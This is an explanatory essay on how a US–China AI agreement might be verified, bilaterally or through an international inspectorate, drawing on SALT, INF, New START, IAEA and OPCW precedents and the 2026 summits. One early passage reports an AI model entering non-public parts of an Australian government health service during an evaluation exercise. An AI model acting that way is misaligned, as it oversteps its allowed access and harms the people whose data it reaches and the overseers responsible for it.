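# Bilateral versus multilateral verification of a US–China agreement on AI

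## What verification has to do, and where US–China talks on AI stand

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence about whether a party keeps an agreement and judging compliance from it. Governments have used it for limits on missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons. The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, have not agreed to limit the technology, but their leaders met three times in 2026 and discussed its risks. Researchers have begun to work out how each side could verify a limit if they accepted one.

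Most designs are based on one of two models. Under the bilateral model, which Washington and Moscow developed in the Cold War, each party monitors the other with its own intelligence and raises its doubts in a private joint body. Under the multilateral model, an international organisation with its own inspectors checks compliance and reports to every member of the treaty. Some proposals combine the two models, so that the two powers verify independently and also share an international technical body.

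Verification matters because a limit on AI is worth having, for either power, only if the other keeps it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compared with no agreement, each side gains 1 if both keep the limit and loses 4 if it keeps the limit while its rival secretly breaks it. A government that puts the chance of secret cheating at p then expects to gain (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p, which is positive only when p is below one in five. If each government puts the chance at one in three, both will refuse an agreement that would benefit both if kept, even if neither intends to cheat. Verification can lower p because it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond, and because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. But a false alarm may end an agreement that both sides were keeping, and inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see commercial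 and military secrets.

Third states, meaning all states other than the United States and China, whether or not they join the agreement, would bear part of the risk if neither power kept a limit. A small case from 2026 shows how an American company's internal work can affect another country. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the international community as having a strong interest in cooperation between the two leading AI powers, but that interest does not give third states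 any way to find out whether the cooperation is real.

### The steps of verification

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that both governments promised not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation.

Each government would first declare its large data centres, listing the number and type of chips in each and perhaps their main uses. Without such a list, a satellite picture of a big building with its own electricity substation is not evidence of a violation. Once a government has promised that its list is complete, it has to explain any such building that is missing from it.

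Monitoring means checking the declarations against the facts. Some of it would rely on national technical means, the term for a state's own remote monitoring of treaty compliance, such as by satellite or signals interception. Some could rely on cameras, seals or sensors that the parties allow into declared sites. Monitoring mostly turns up oddities with several possible explanations. A building missing from the declarations might be a secret training site, a warehouse or a clerical omission.

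So whoever doubts a party's compliance asks for clarification. In a bilateral treaty, the parties usually do this through a consultative commission, a private standing body where they raise and settle such doubts. The multilateral counterpart is an inspectorate, an international body whose own staff check compliance for all members of a treaty and can ask for clarification themselves. The staff may be acting on a tip, which is information from a state's intelligence that suggests a violation. The state that supplies it may have its own reasons for wanting the accused to look guilty.

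If the answer does not settle the matter, an inspection is needed. Routine inspections cover declared sites. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request, and it matters most for undeclared sites. In a party-on-party inspection, officials of one treaty party inspect another party.

A compliance finding is a formal judgment, made after the evidence is collected, that a party has or has not broken the agreement. Under a purely bilateral treaty, each side makes its own finding, and the two may disagree. An inspectorate can give all members a single finding, although member governments may still dispute it.

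If one side violates the agreement, the other can protest, suspend its own compliance or leave. An inspectorate cannot do any of these, and its strongest step is usually to refer the case to a political body, normally the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both hold vetoes.

All this would have to happen faster for AI than it has for older weapons. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection protocols date from 1997 and still largely hold, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. If clarification, inspection and a finding together took a year, the finding could well concern a model that newer ones had already surpassed.

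### What an AI agreement would watch

The main things to watch would be chips, data centres, large training runs and research staff. Inspectors can count chips, and exporters keep records of them, but American export records will reveal less about China's stock as Chinese firms make more of their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were placing few orders for the Nvidia chips available to them while China built up its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so satellite images and grid data can help to find them, but they may be outside the country that uses them. Also in November, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. A limit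 would most plausibly restrict large training runs, but without equipment on or near the chips, an observer would struggle to tell a training run from other heavy use of the same machines. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Research staff are the hardest to list. They matter because better methods get more capability out of the same computation, and because people who work on a secret project are among the few who could report it.

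### Who has done the inspecting

A database at Uppsala University in Sweden gives a rough statistical picture of earlier practice. It holds 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, dated 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it to examine who the inspectors were. Their short analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

They distinguish three inspector models. In the most common, party-on-party, states inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every departing truck for SS-20 missiles, which the treaty banned. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates a new organisation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, created the Organisation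 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 100 inspectors. In the delegated model, the parties use inspectors from an existing body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, became the inspector for the later Non-Proliferation Treaty and now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The analysis treats inspectors from any international body, new or existing, as institutional.

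Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. The database also has ten clauses in which parties promise not to interfere with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring equipment at eight to nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors.

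The counts record what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how often inspectors caught violations, missed them or raised false alarms. They therefore cannot show that party-on-party inspection worked better between two parties, or that institutional inspection worked better among many. Nor can they establish that the United States and China should choose party-on-party inspection because their agreement would have only two parties.

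Other factors could have produced the same pattern. Two states form one pair, while 190 states form 17,955 pairs, so a large treaty that relied on mutual inspection would be close to unmanageable however good the inspectors were. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give this reason, and add that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The second reason is about how well verification performs, which the counts do not test. The treaties they name as examples of clauses protecting national technical means (the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, SALT I, INF and START) were also all agreements between Washington and Moscow. Negotiators could reuse language from one treaty to the next, and both sides had satellites worth protecting, so the ten clauses represent considerably fewer than ten independent choices.

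The numbers are also small. Institutional cases make up 4.9% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, which is fewer than five whatever the exact denominator. The count of ten covers only one database. Members of the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has yet to enter into force, also agree not to interfere with one another's national technical means, so such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be less novel than the analysis suggests.

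The counts do show that governments have repeatedly accepted foreign officials at their missile plants and international civil servants at their chemical and nuclear plants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues treat the multilateral figure as strong precedent for institutional inspectors, and propose a new AI inspectorate on that basis. But they examine what a multilateral AI treaty would need and set aside whether US–China relations would permit one. An agreement between the two countries would be bilateral but would affect everyone else, and the database has no category for such agreements.

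### The talks of 2026

The two governments had discussed AI before, in Geneva in 2024, but made no meaningful progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

The current round of talks began when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both powers could try to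 keep models from criminals and terrorists without limiting themselves at all.

President Xi Jinping came to Washington in September. Just before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Even so, the White House fact sheet on the summit, as excerpted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue, which it still called the "AI Dialogue", in a one-page statement with few details, according to Fortune's *China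 and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments can hold talks under different names, but a treaty would need one definition of what it covers.

Bessent said that either government should be able to use the channel to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the public materials did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) had raised similar doubts in September. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

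A channel of this kind could prevent such a mistake but still contribute little to verification. As Bessent describes it, the government that had the incident makes the call, and a state secretly breaking a limit would have no reason to do so. In a consultative commission, the government with doubts can demand an explanation. The dialogue may grow into something like a commission, but neither government has announced that as its purpose. Bessent's stated aims, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), were to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstanding and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list testing.

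The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout mentions no AI mechanism. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of strategic stability, but did not say it would cover AI.

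American accounts of the same meeting go further than the Xinhua readout, whose closest phrase is the general one about human control. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent's account is firmer because he described a specific commitment on the record. That commitment would be exceptionally hard to verify, because whether a human made a military decision depends on what happened inside a command system, which satellites cannot observe.

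It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November, and the fact sheet's deadline may have referred to the leaders' meeting, which is how The Korea Times read it.

The two presidents also disagree about international rules. At the APEC meeting Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position is an obstacle to an international inspectorate. He has also rejected any joint work with Xi on governing AI, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, so his opposition to global rules does not imply support for a bilateral limit. Xi's call for common rules does not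 amount to consent to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

As of early December 2026, neither the Chinese readouts nor the published AI passages of the September fact sheet provide for verification. They contain no declarations, no right to ask about the other side's conduct, no inspections and no procedure for judging compliance. They also set no limit on AI development that such a procedure could check. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls will still be open then.

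## The case for a bilateral arrangement

If talks between the United States and China ever produced a limit on AI, the simplest way to verify it would be for the two countries to do so themselves. Most of the arguments for this bilateral approach come from experience verifying limits on Soviet missiles, and Americans who served on the first US–Soviet verification commission made several of these arguments.

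One argument for a bilateral arrangement is that it would bind the countries most able to break the limit. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) describes them as the two countries building the world's most advanced AI systems. If so, a limit on those two covers the systems that matter most, and a treaty with 190 members would mostly add governments with nothing to give up. This argument weakens if a third country catches up. Two parties can also agree sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed their first agreements in May 1972. Two and a half years is a long time in AI development, but a larger conference is unlikely to have been faster.

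Governments are also reluctant to rest their security on somebody else's judgment. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told a secret hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the basic question about any arms control agreement is whether the country is better off with it, and that the President and the Senate must answer that themselves (*Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). On this view, an American president who believed that China was secretly training a prohibited model would not be reassured because an international inspector had found nothing, and neither would a Chinese leader in the same position. Each would act on their own government's evidence, whatever the treaty said. The drawback is that nobody can settle the dispute when the two governments disagree.

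Under a bilateral treaty, only one foreign government would learn the secrets that inspectors see in data centres, though it is the one each side would least like to tell. But the rival would presumably belong to an international body as well, and might have nationals on its staff, so an inspectorate could expose the secrets to more governments without keeping them from the rival. Much depends on how well an inspectorate keeps information from its member governments. An accusation can also reveal what the accuser's satellites and intercepts pick up. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising a compliance question and defending its position, but he was talking about private meetings with one other delegation.

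Privacy also helps the accused. A government that has been careless, or has been testing how far it can go, can quietly stop and maintain that it was never in breach. Once the accusation is public, stopping looks like a confession. Graybeal said that private talks let the two sides clear up ambiguous situations before outsiders concluded that there had been a violation and the agreements were falling apart. Robert Buchheim, who held the post in 1979, believed that confidentiality had contributed substantially to the commission's success. Both men had led the American side of the commission, and they spoke while the Senate was considering SALT II, a second treaty that would have given the commission more to do, so the individual cases are better evidence than their praise.

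### What the 1972 treaty set up

SALT I consists of two agreements signed on the same day: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which limited launchers for offensive missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each party is to check compliance with its own national technical means and may not interfere with the other's. Neither party may use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by those means, although it need not change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. The Interim Agreement contains the same rules.

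Two powers with spy satellites promised not to blind each other's satellites and not to hide from them. An AI agreement could borrow these clauses almost word for word, but it would need to word the exemption carefully, because a data centre's roof conceals nearly everything of interest and no agreement is going to forbid roofs.

Satellites also influenced the choice of what to limit. According to Graybeal, American planners switched their attention from missiles to launchers around 1966 because national technical means could monitor launchers more easily.

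Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the parties would consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", volunteer information, discuss unintended interference with satellites, agree on procedures for dismantling weapons, and consider amendments. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as it liked. They met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, although the American negotiators had made clear that this gave the commission no veto over either government's actions. The commission also could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

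The United States reviewed doubts about Soviet compliance at several levels before raising them in Geneva. A Defense Department paper that accompanies Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum, describes the procedure. Intelligence analysts reported something odd, and an interagency working group decided whether it raised a compliance question. A more senior panel took the important or disputed cases. In every case, the President decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow.

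### The Minuteman shelters

The Soviet Union raised several complaints of its own, but Graybeal thought only one was real and legitimate. It concerned the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos during construction and modernisation. Until 1972 these covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, for work that included hardening the silos, crews began to use prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of them stood over silos at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather. Soviet satellites could not see the work underneath, so Moscow could not tell whether the agreement prohibited it.

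Moscow complained through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the commission in January 1975 that the shelters concealed activity from its national technical means, and said the Americans should stop using them at once. The Americans answered that the shelters kept the weather off so that crews could cure concrete and weld in suitable conditions. The two sides could both be right, because a shelter put up against snow also hides a silo from satellites, and the rule forbade only deliberate concealment.

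Early in 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should cover its silos with shelters that impede verification. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half, while insisting that it had complied all along. The Soviet side said that the smaller shelters still impeded verification, and the Americans replied that they had done enough. Soviet delegates raised the complaint again in November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations, saying that the shelters made it even harder to tell silos for the Minuteman II, which carried one warhead, from silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several. In May 1979 the United States gave up the shelters, and the two sides included in SALT II a ban on any that impede verification. The State Department's account of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing, contains no US admission of a breach.

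Private talks are meant to make this sort of correction possible, but this one took six years, and the final step came in treaty negotiations rather than in the commission. A dispute of that length would span three to twelve of the AI capability cycles that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe.

Other disputes ended sooner. During 1973 and 1974 American intelligence picked up signs that a radar belonging to the SA-5, an anti-aircraft system, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which might have been a first step towards a prohibited missile defence. The United States raised it in the commission in February 1975, and by the end of the month the signals had stopped. Soviet delegates said that spring that they had not tested any air-defence radar in that way, and in April the Americans dropped the matter. In another case the Soviet side admitted, before the United States asked, that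 it had failed to finish dismantling 41 old launchers on time. It promised to finish by 1 June 1976 and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would start sea trials until then, and it kept both commitments.

The commission could do little about gaps in the agreement. The Interim Agreement barred the parties from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet negotiators had refused to define "heavy", so the United States announced its own definition. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which had about 50% more volume than the earlier light missile, the SS-11. The Americans complained, but the commission had no agreed rule to apply, and negotiators eventually wrote a definition into SALT II. An AI agreement that left "large training run" undefined would have the same problem, probably within months.

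Privacy also lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. In April 1983, Pringle reported in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty* that the Reagan administration had made charges of Soviet violations public, abandoning a practice of settling disputes in secret that had worked for a decade. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission's role shrank throughout Reagan's first term, and that allegations of cheating aired in the press made useful dialogue even harder. The commission never settled the argument over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

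### What inspectors and data exchanges added

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles and added inspectors to the bilateral model. The text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), keeps the earlier rules on national technical means. To prevent an old dispute from recurring, it also expressly excludes ordinary environmental shelters in missile deployment areas from what counts as concealment.

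American inspectors lived at Votkinsk because the plant there assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked, from the outside, like a stage of a banned one. Satellites could not have distinguished the two. The INF Treaty therefore let the inspectors watch the factory's gates, but not its workshops. The United States had no comparable plant, so Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a former missile factory at Magna, Utah, where they were concerned with vehicles long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

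Permitted and prohibited training runs look alike from outside, and Votkinsk may be the nearest Cold War precedent for this problem. The precedent is imperfect because inspectors there could rule out most lorries by measuring them, whereas a trained model can be sent out of a building by cable.

Each side could also inspect the other's bases and support sites 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five. That allowed each side 185 visits, not counting those to check the initial declarations and the destruction of the missiles. The right extended to "basing countries", meaning other countries where either side kept its missiles. An AI agreement might also cover data centres abroad, if the host governments consented.

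For up to three years, each side also had to help the other's satellites observe its longer-range mobile missiles. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at a missile base. The other side had to do so within six hours and leave the missiles in full view until twelve hours after the request. Either side could also call a meeting of a new Special Verification Commission to resolve compliance questions. The treaty ended in 2019, after a long dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

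After the quarrels of the early 1980s, Washington and Moscow returned to settling disputes privately. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, a joint commission handled disagreements, and none rose to the level of an alleged violation, according to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the successor treaty, in The Moscow Times (2010).

That successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) explains that each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites that held deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Some observers worried because New START ended the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the 18 inspections accomplished as much as 28 had under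 the 1991 treaty, and that there were half as many sites to cover. Both sides used all 18 in the first year, and by 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,200 notifications of movements, launches and other changes, according to the State Department.

Under New START, the declarations and the inspections depended on each other. Twice a year each side declared its total of deployed warheads and the number at each base. When inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the host declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked it against the declaration. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes this procedure and adds that the risk of exposure could deter false declarations.

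Inspecting one missile at a time can reveal cheating if the inspections are repeated. Suppose, for illustration, that one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared. A single random check would miss the cheating 90% of the time, but ten independent checks would all miss it only about 35% of the time. Data-centre inspectors could use the same method, since they could not examine every chip either. It works only if the host cannot hide violations after the inspectors choose what to examine, and violations are easier to hide in software than on a missile.

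### When relations fail

New START is also the best evidence against the bilateral model, because its verification stopped when the two governments fell out. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission last met in October 2021, and Russia suspended its cooperation with inspections in August 2022, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. PBS describes the suspension as a protest against American support for Ukraine. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia's stated reason was difficulty getting equal access to American sites.

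The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that President Vladimir Putin suspended the whole treaty in February 2023, this time citing Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States proposed an emergency session of the commission in March, but Russia refused, so the commission did not meet when there was most to discuss. The United States could then retaliate only by withholding its own data and, from June, its notifications.

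New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its central limits informally for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

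Defenders of the bilateral model can answer that the satellites kept working. The U.S. State Department judged "with high confidence" that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024, when the suspension was in force all year. It could not rule out that Russia had gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) points out that this suspicion also came from national technical means. Gottemoeller likewise said that American intelligence could tell on its own whether Russia was breaking its promises, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Liang reports that even after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. A government that shuts out its rival's inspectors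 can also shut out inspectors from an international body.

This answer is good for missiles but weaker for AI. The U.S. State Department says that declarations and inspections supplied information that national technical means could not provide alone, including a check on the number of warheads on a given missile. In an AI agreement, the data centre corresponds to the missile, and what its chips are doing corresponds to the warheads. Satellites would still find large buildings after a breakdown, but the agreement would be about what happened inside them. American analysts judging Russia in 2024 could also draw on years of earlier inspections and data exchanges. A US–China agreement that broke down in its second year would leave analysts very little information of that kind.

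In 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on strategic stability because of arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which doubts that governments can still keep arms control fully separate from their other disputes. A new dispute over Taiwan might stop the work of an AI commission just as quickly. The federation suggests planning for verification without inspectors. Under "cooperative technical means", each state would use national or commercial remote sensing to count the other's launchers and bombers. Dumbacher is more hopeful in *Nukes Without Limits*, and maintains that the end of New START does not prevent the United States from applying to China the lessons of its cooperation with Russia.

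### Doubts about any AI pact, and the parallel approach

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit, raises the more basic objection that neither side could tell whether the other was complying, however good their relations were. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that breaks the rules looks the same as one that keeps them. A party that honoured the pact would therefore lose ground to one that cheated.

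R Street supports this with two precedents. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built as it pleased, while the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The Soviet case is much more worrying, but the convention had no inspection system, so the case shows the danger of a ban without verification and is little evidence of how well verification works. Japan announced its departure, and better verification would not have kept it in the treaty system.

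R Street's point about tonnage is harder to dismiss, because a limit on AI capability would face exactly the difficulty it describes. The SALT negotiators had a similar problem with missiles, so they limited launchers instead, which they could count. An AI agreement might limit chips or the size of training runs for the same reason. These limits would track capability less closely and would need frequent revision as methods improved. If R Street is right that nobody can find a workable substitute for tonnage, an international inspectorate would have the same problem.

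R Street favours continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and channels for managing a crisis, provided that none of them becomes an enforceable limit on American companies. The two governments' dialogue and incident channel have met that condition so far.

Sheehan, at Carnegie, wants something more substantial, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems because its own security required it, whatever the other did. Meanwhile, American and Chinese specialists would exchange methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a bonus. He also opposes loosening export controls in exchange for progress on safety.

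Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation tends to reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is useful to know even though it does not guarantee how that side will act. These exchanges would not amount to verification. American officials could not take a Chinese assurance on trust, and Sheehan does not ask them to. He concedes that the approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

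Bilateral talks on AI thus currently have more support than a bilateral verification system. In practice, though, talks may take up verification early. The United States proposed a forum for compliance questions in the second week of the SALT negotiations, two and a half years before the negotiations produced an agreement.

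## The case for an international inspectorate

A consultative commission informs only the two governments that sit on it. In 1975 Brazil had no spy satellites and no access to the secret proceedings in Geneva, so it could not find out for itself whether the Soviet Union was complying with SALT I. An inspectorate serves every member of a treaty, so states without satellites also learn whether others are complying. With AI, most states would be in Brazil's position. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data that put about three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Most third states could neither detect a secret training project in those countries nor match it.

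A standing staff also gets to know what it inspects. The IAEA has a team for every state that has accepted its safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each team reviews all the information about its state, draws up the yearly inspection plan and drafts the conclusions, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a paper for the agency's governing board. American inspectors also learned a great deal about Soviet missile bases, but that knowledge belonged only to the US government.

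Andersson Sundén and colleagues put more weight on credibility. If Washington alone accused Beijing of running a banned project, Beijing could reply that Washington wanted an excuse for tighter export controls, and a third country such as Indonesia would have little basis for deciding which to believe. Under Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's staff may not take instructions from any government, and member governments promise not to try to influence them. Governments could break this promise, but it gives outsiders some reason to believe the staff over a rival government. Washington could still compare the inspectors' report with its own intelligence and reach its own judgment, as Graybeal thought it must.

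Supporters also argue that an inspectorate applies the same rules to everyone. The OPCW does, and both the United States and China are members, but the IAEA does not. Both countries are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In those states, the agency checks only material in selected facilities that the states have volunteered. They may later withdraw the material, and they choose which of the agency's newer inspection measures to accept. An AI inspectorate closely modelled on the IAEA would therefore apply its weakest rules to the two countries it most needed to inspect.

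### How the IAEA handles a tip

If one government's satellite photographs what looks like a secret uranium-enrichment plant in a country without nuclear weapons, three texts determine what the IAEA can do. They are its Statute; its 1972 model safeguards agreement, the template for its agreements with such countries; and the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access in states that accept it. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* traces the protocol to the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, of an Iraqi weapons programme that annual inspections of declared sites had almost entirely missed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints both the model agreement and the protocol.

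Any IAEA member may submit a tip. Article VIII of the agency's Statute asks members to share whatever information they judge helpful, so a government can hand over one photograph and withhold the rest. The IAEA also accepts information from organisations and private individuals.

Agency specialists then check whether the source is credible and the technical details make sense. The agency's team for the accused state compares the tip with the state's declarations, past inspection results, scientific papers, trade data and commercial satellite images. Article 2 of the protocol requires a state to describe every building on each of its nuclear sites and supply a map. If the suspect building is on such a site but missing from the map, the team can buy its own satellite image and raise the discrepancy without mentioning the foreign photograph.

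Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, argues that the IAEA works because of this cross-checking. Cross-checking depends on a large stock of records. In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 nuclear accounting entries a year, and tips made up a very small part of its information. It had found some tips accurate and others not credible. An AI inspectorate that received a tip in its first year would have few records to compare it with.

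If the tip passes these checks, the agency asks the accused state about it. Paragraph 69 of the model agreement requires the state to clarify any of its reports on request. Under Article 4 of the protocol, the agency must let the state explain a discrepancy before the agency requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The agency may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. The IAEA reports that its follow-up resolves the concern in most cases.

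If doubts remain, the agency can request more access. Under the model agreement alone, inspectors on routine visits see only agreed points in declared facilities. To see more, the agency must consult the state and seek its agreement to a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77. If the matter is urgent, the agency's Board of Governors can demand action under paragraph 18. Articles 4 and 5 of the protocol give inspectors broader and faster access, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. The agency can also name any location in the country and ask to take environmental samples there. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at an adjacent location or by other means.

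Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board of Governors. The Board consists of member governments with one vote each, and it decides by majority whether a violation occurred. If it finds one, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. This weakens the argument that an international inspectorate would be more credible, because even if neutral staff gather the facts, governments still make the finding, and the accused state can call their votes political.

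Paragraph 19 of the model agreement also lets the Board act on a lesser finding, that the agency is "not able to verify" that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, though the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A government therefore cannot count on protecting itself by hiding evidence. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, since an operator can delete a training run's logs much faster than it can clean up a uranium plant.

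### How the OPCW handles an accusation

At the OPCW, only a member state can make an accusation, and it must do so under its own name. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A state with a doubt can ask the suspected state directly, which must answer within ten days. It can also go through the Executive Council, a smaller body of member governments, which forwards the question within 24 hours. The suspected state again has ten days to reply. If the accuser finds the reply inadequate, the Council can ask for more and have experts from the organisation's staff examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of all members.

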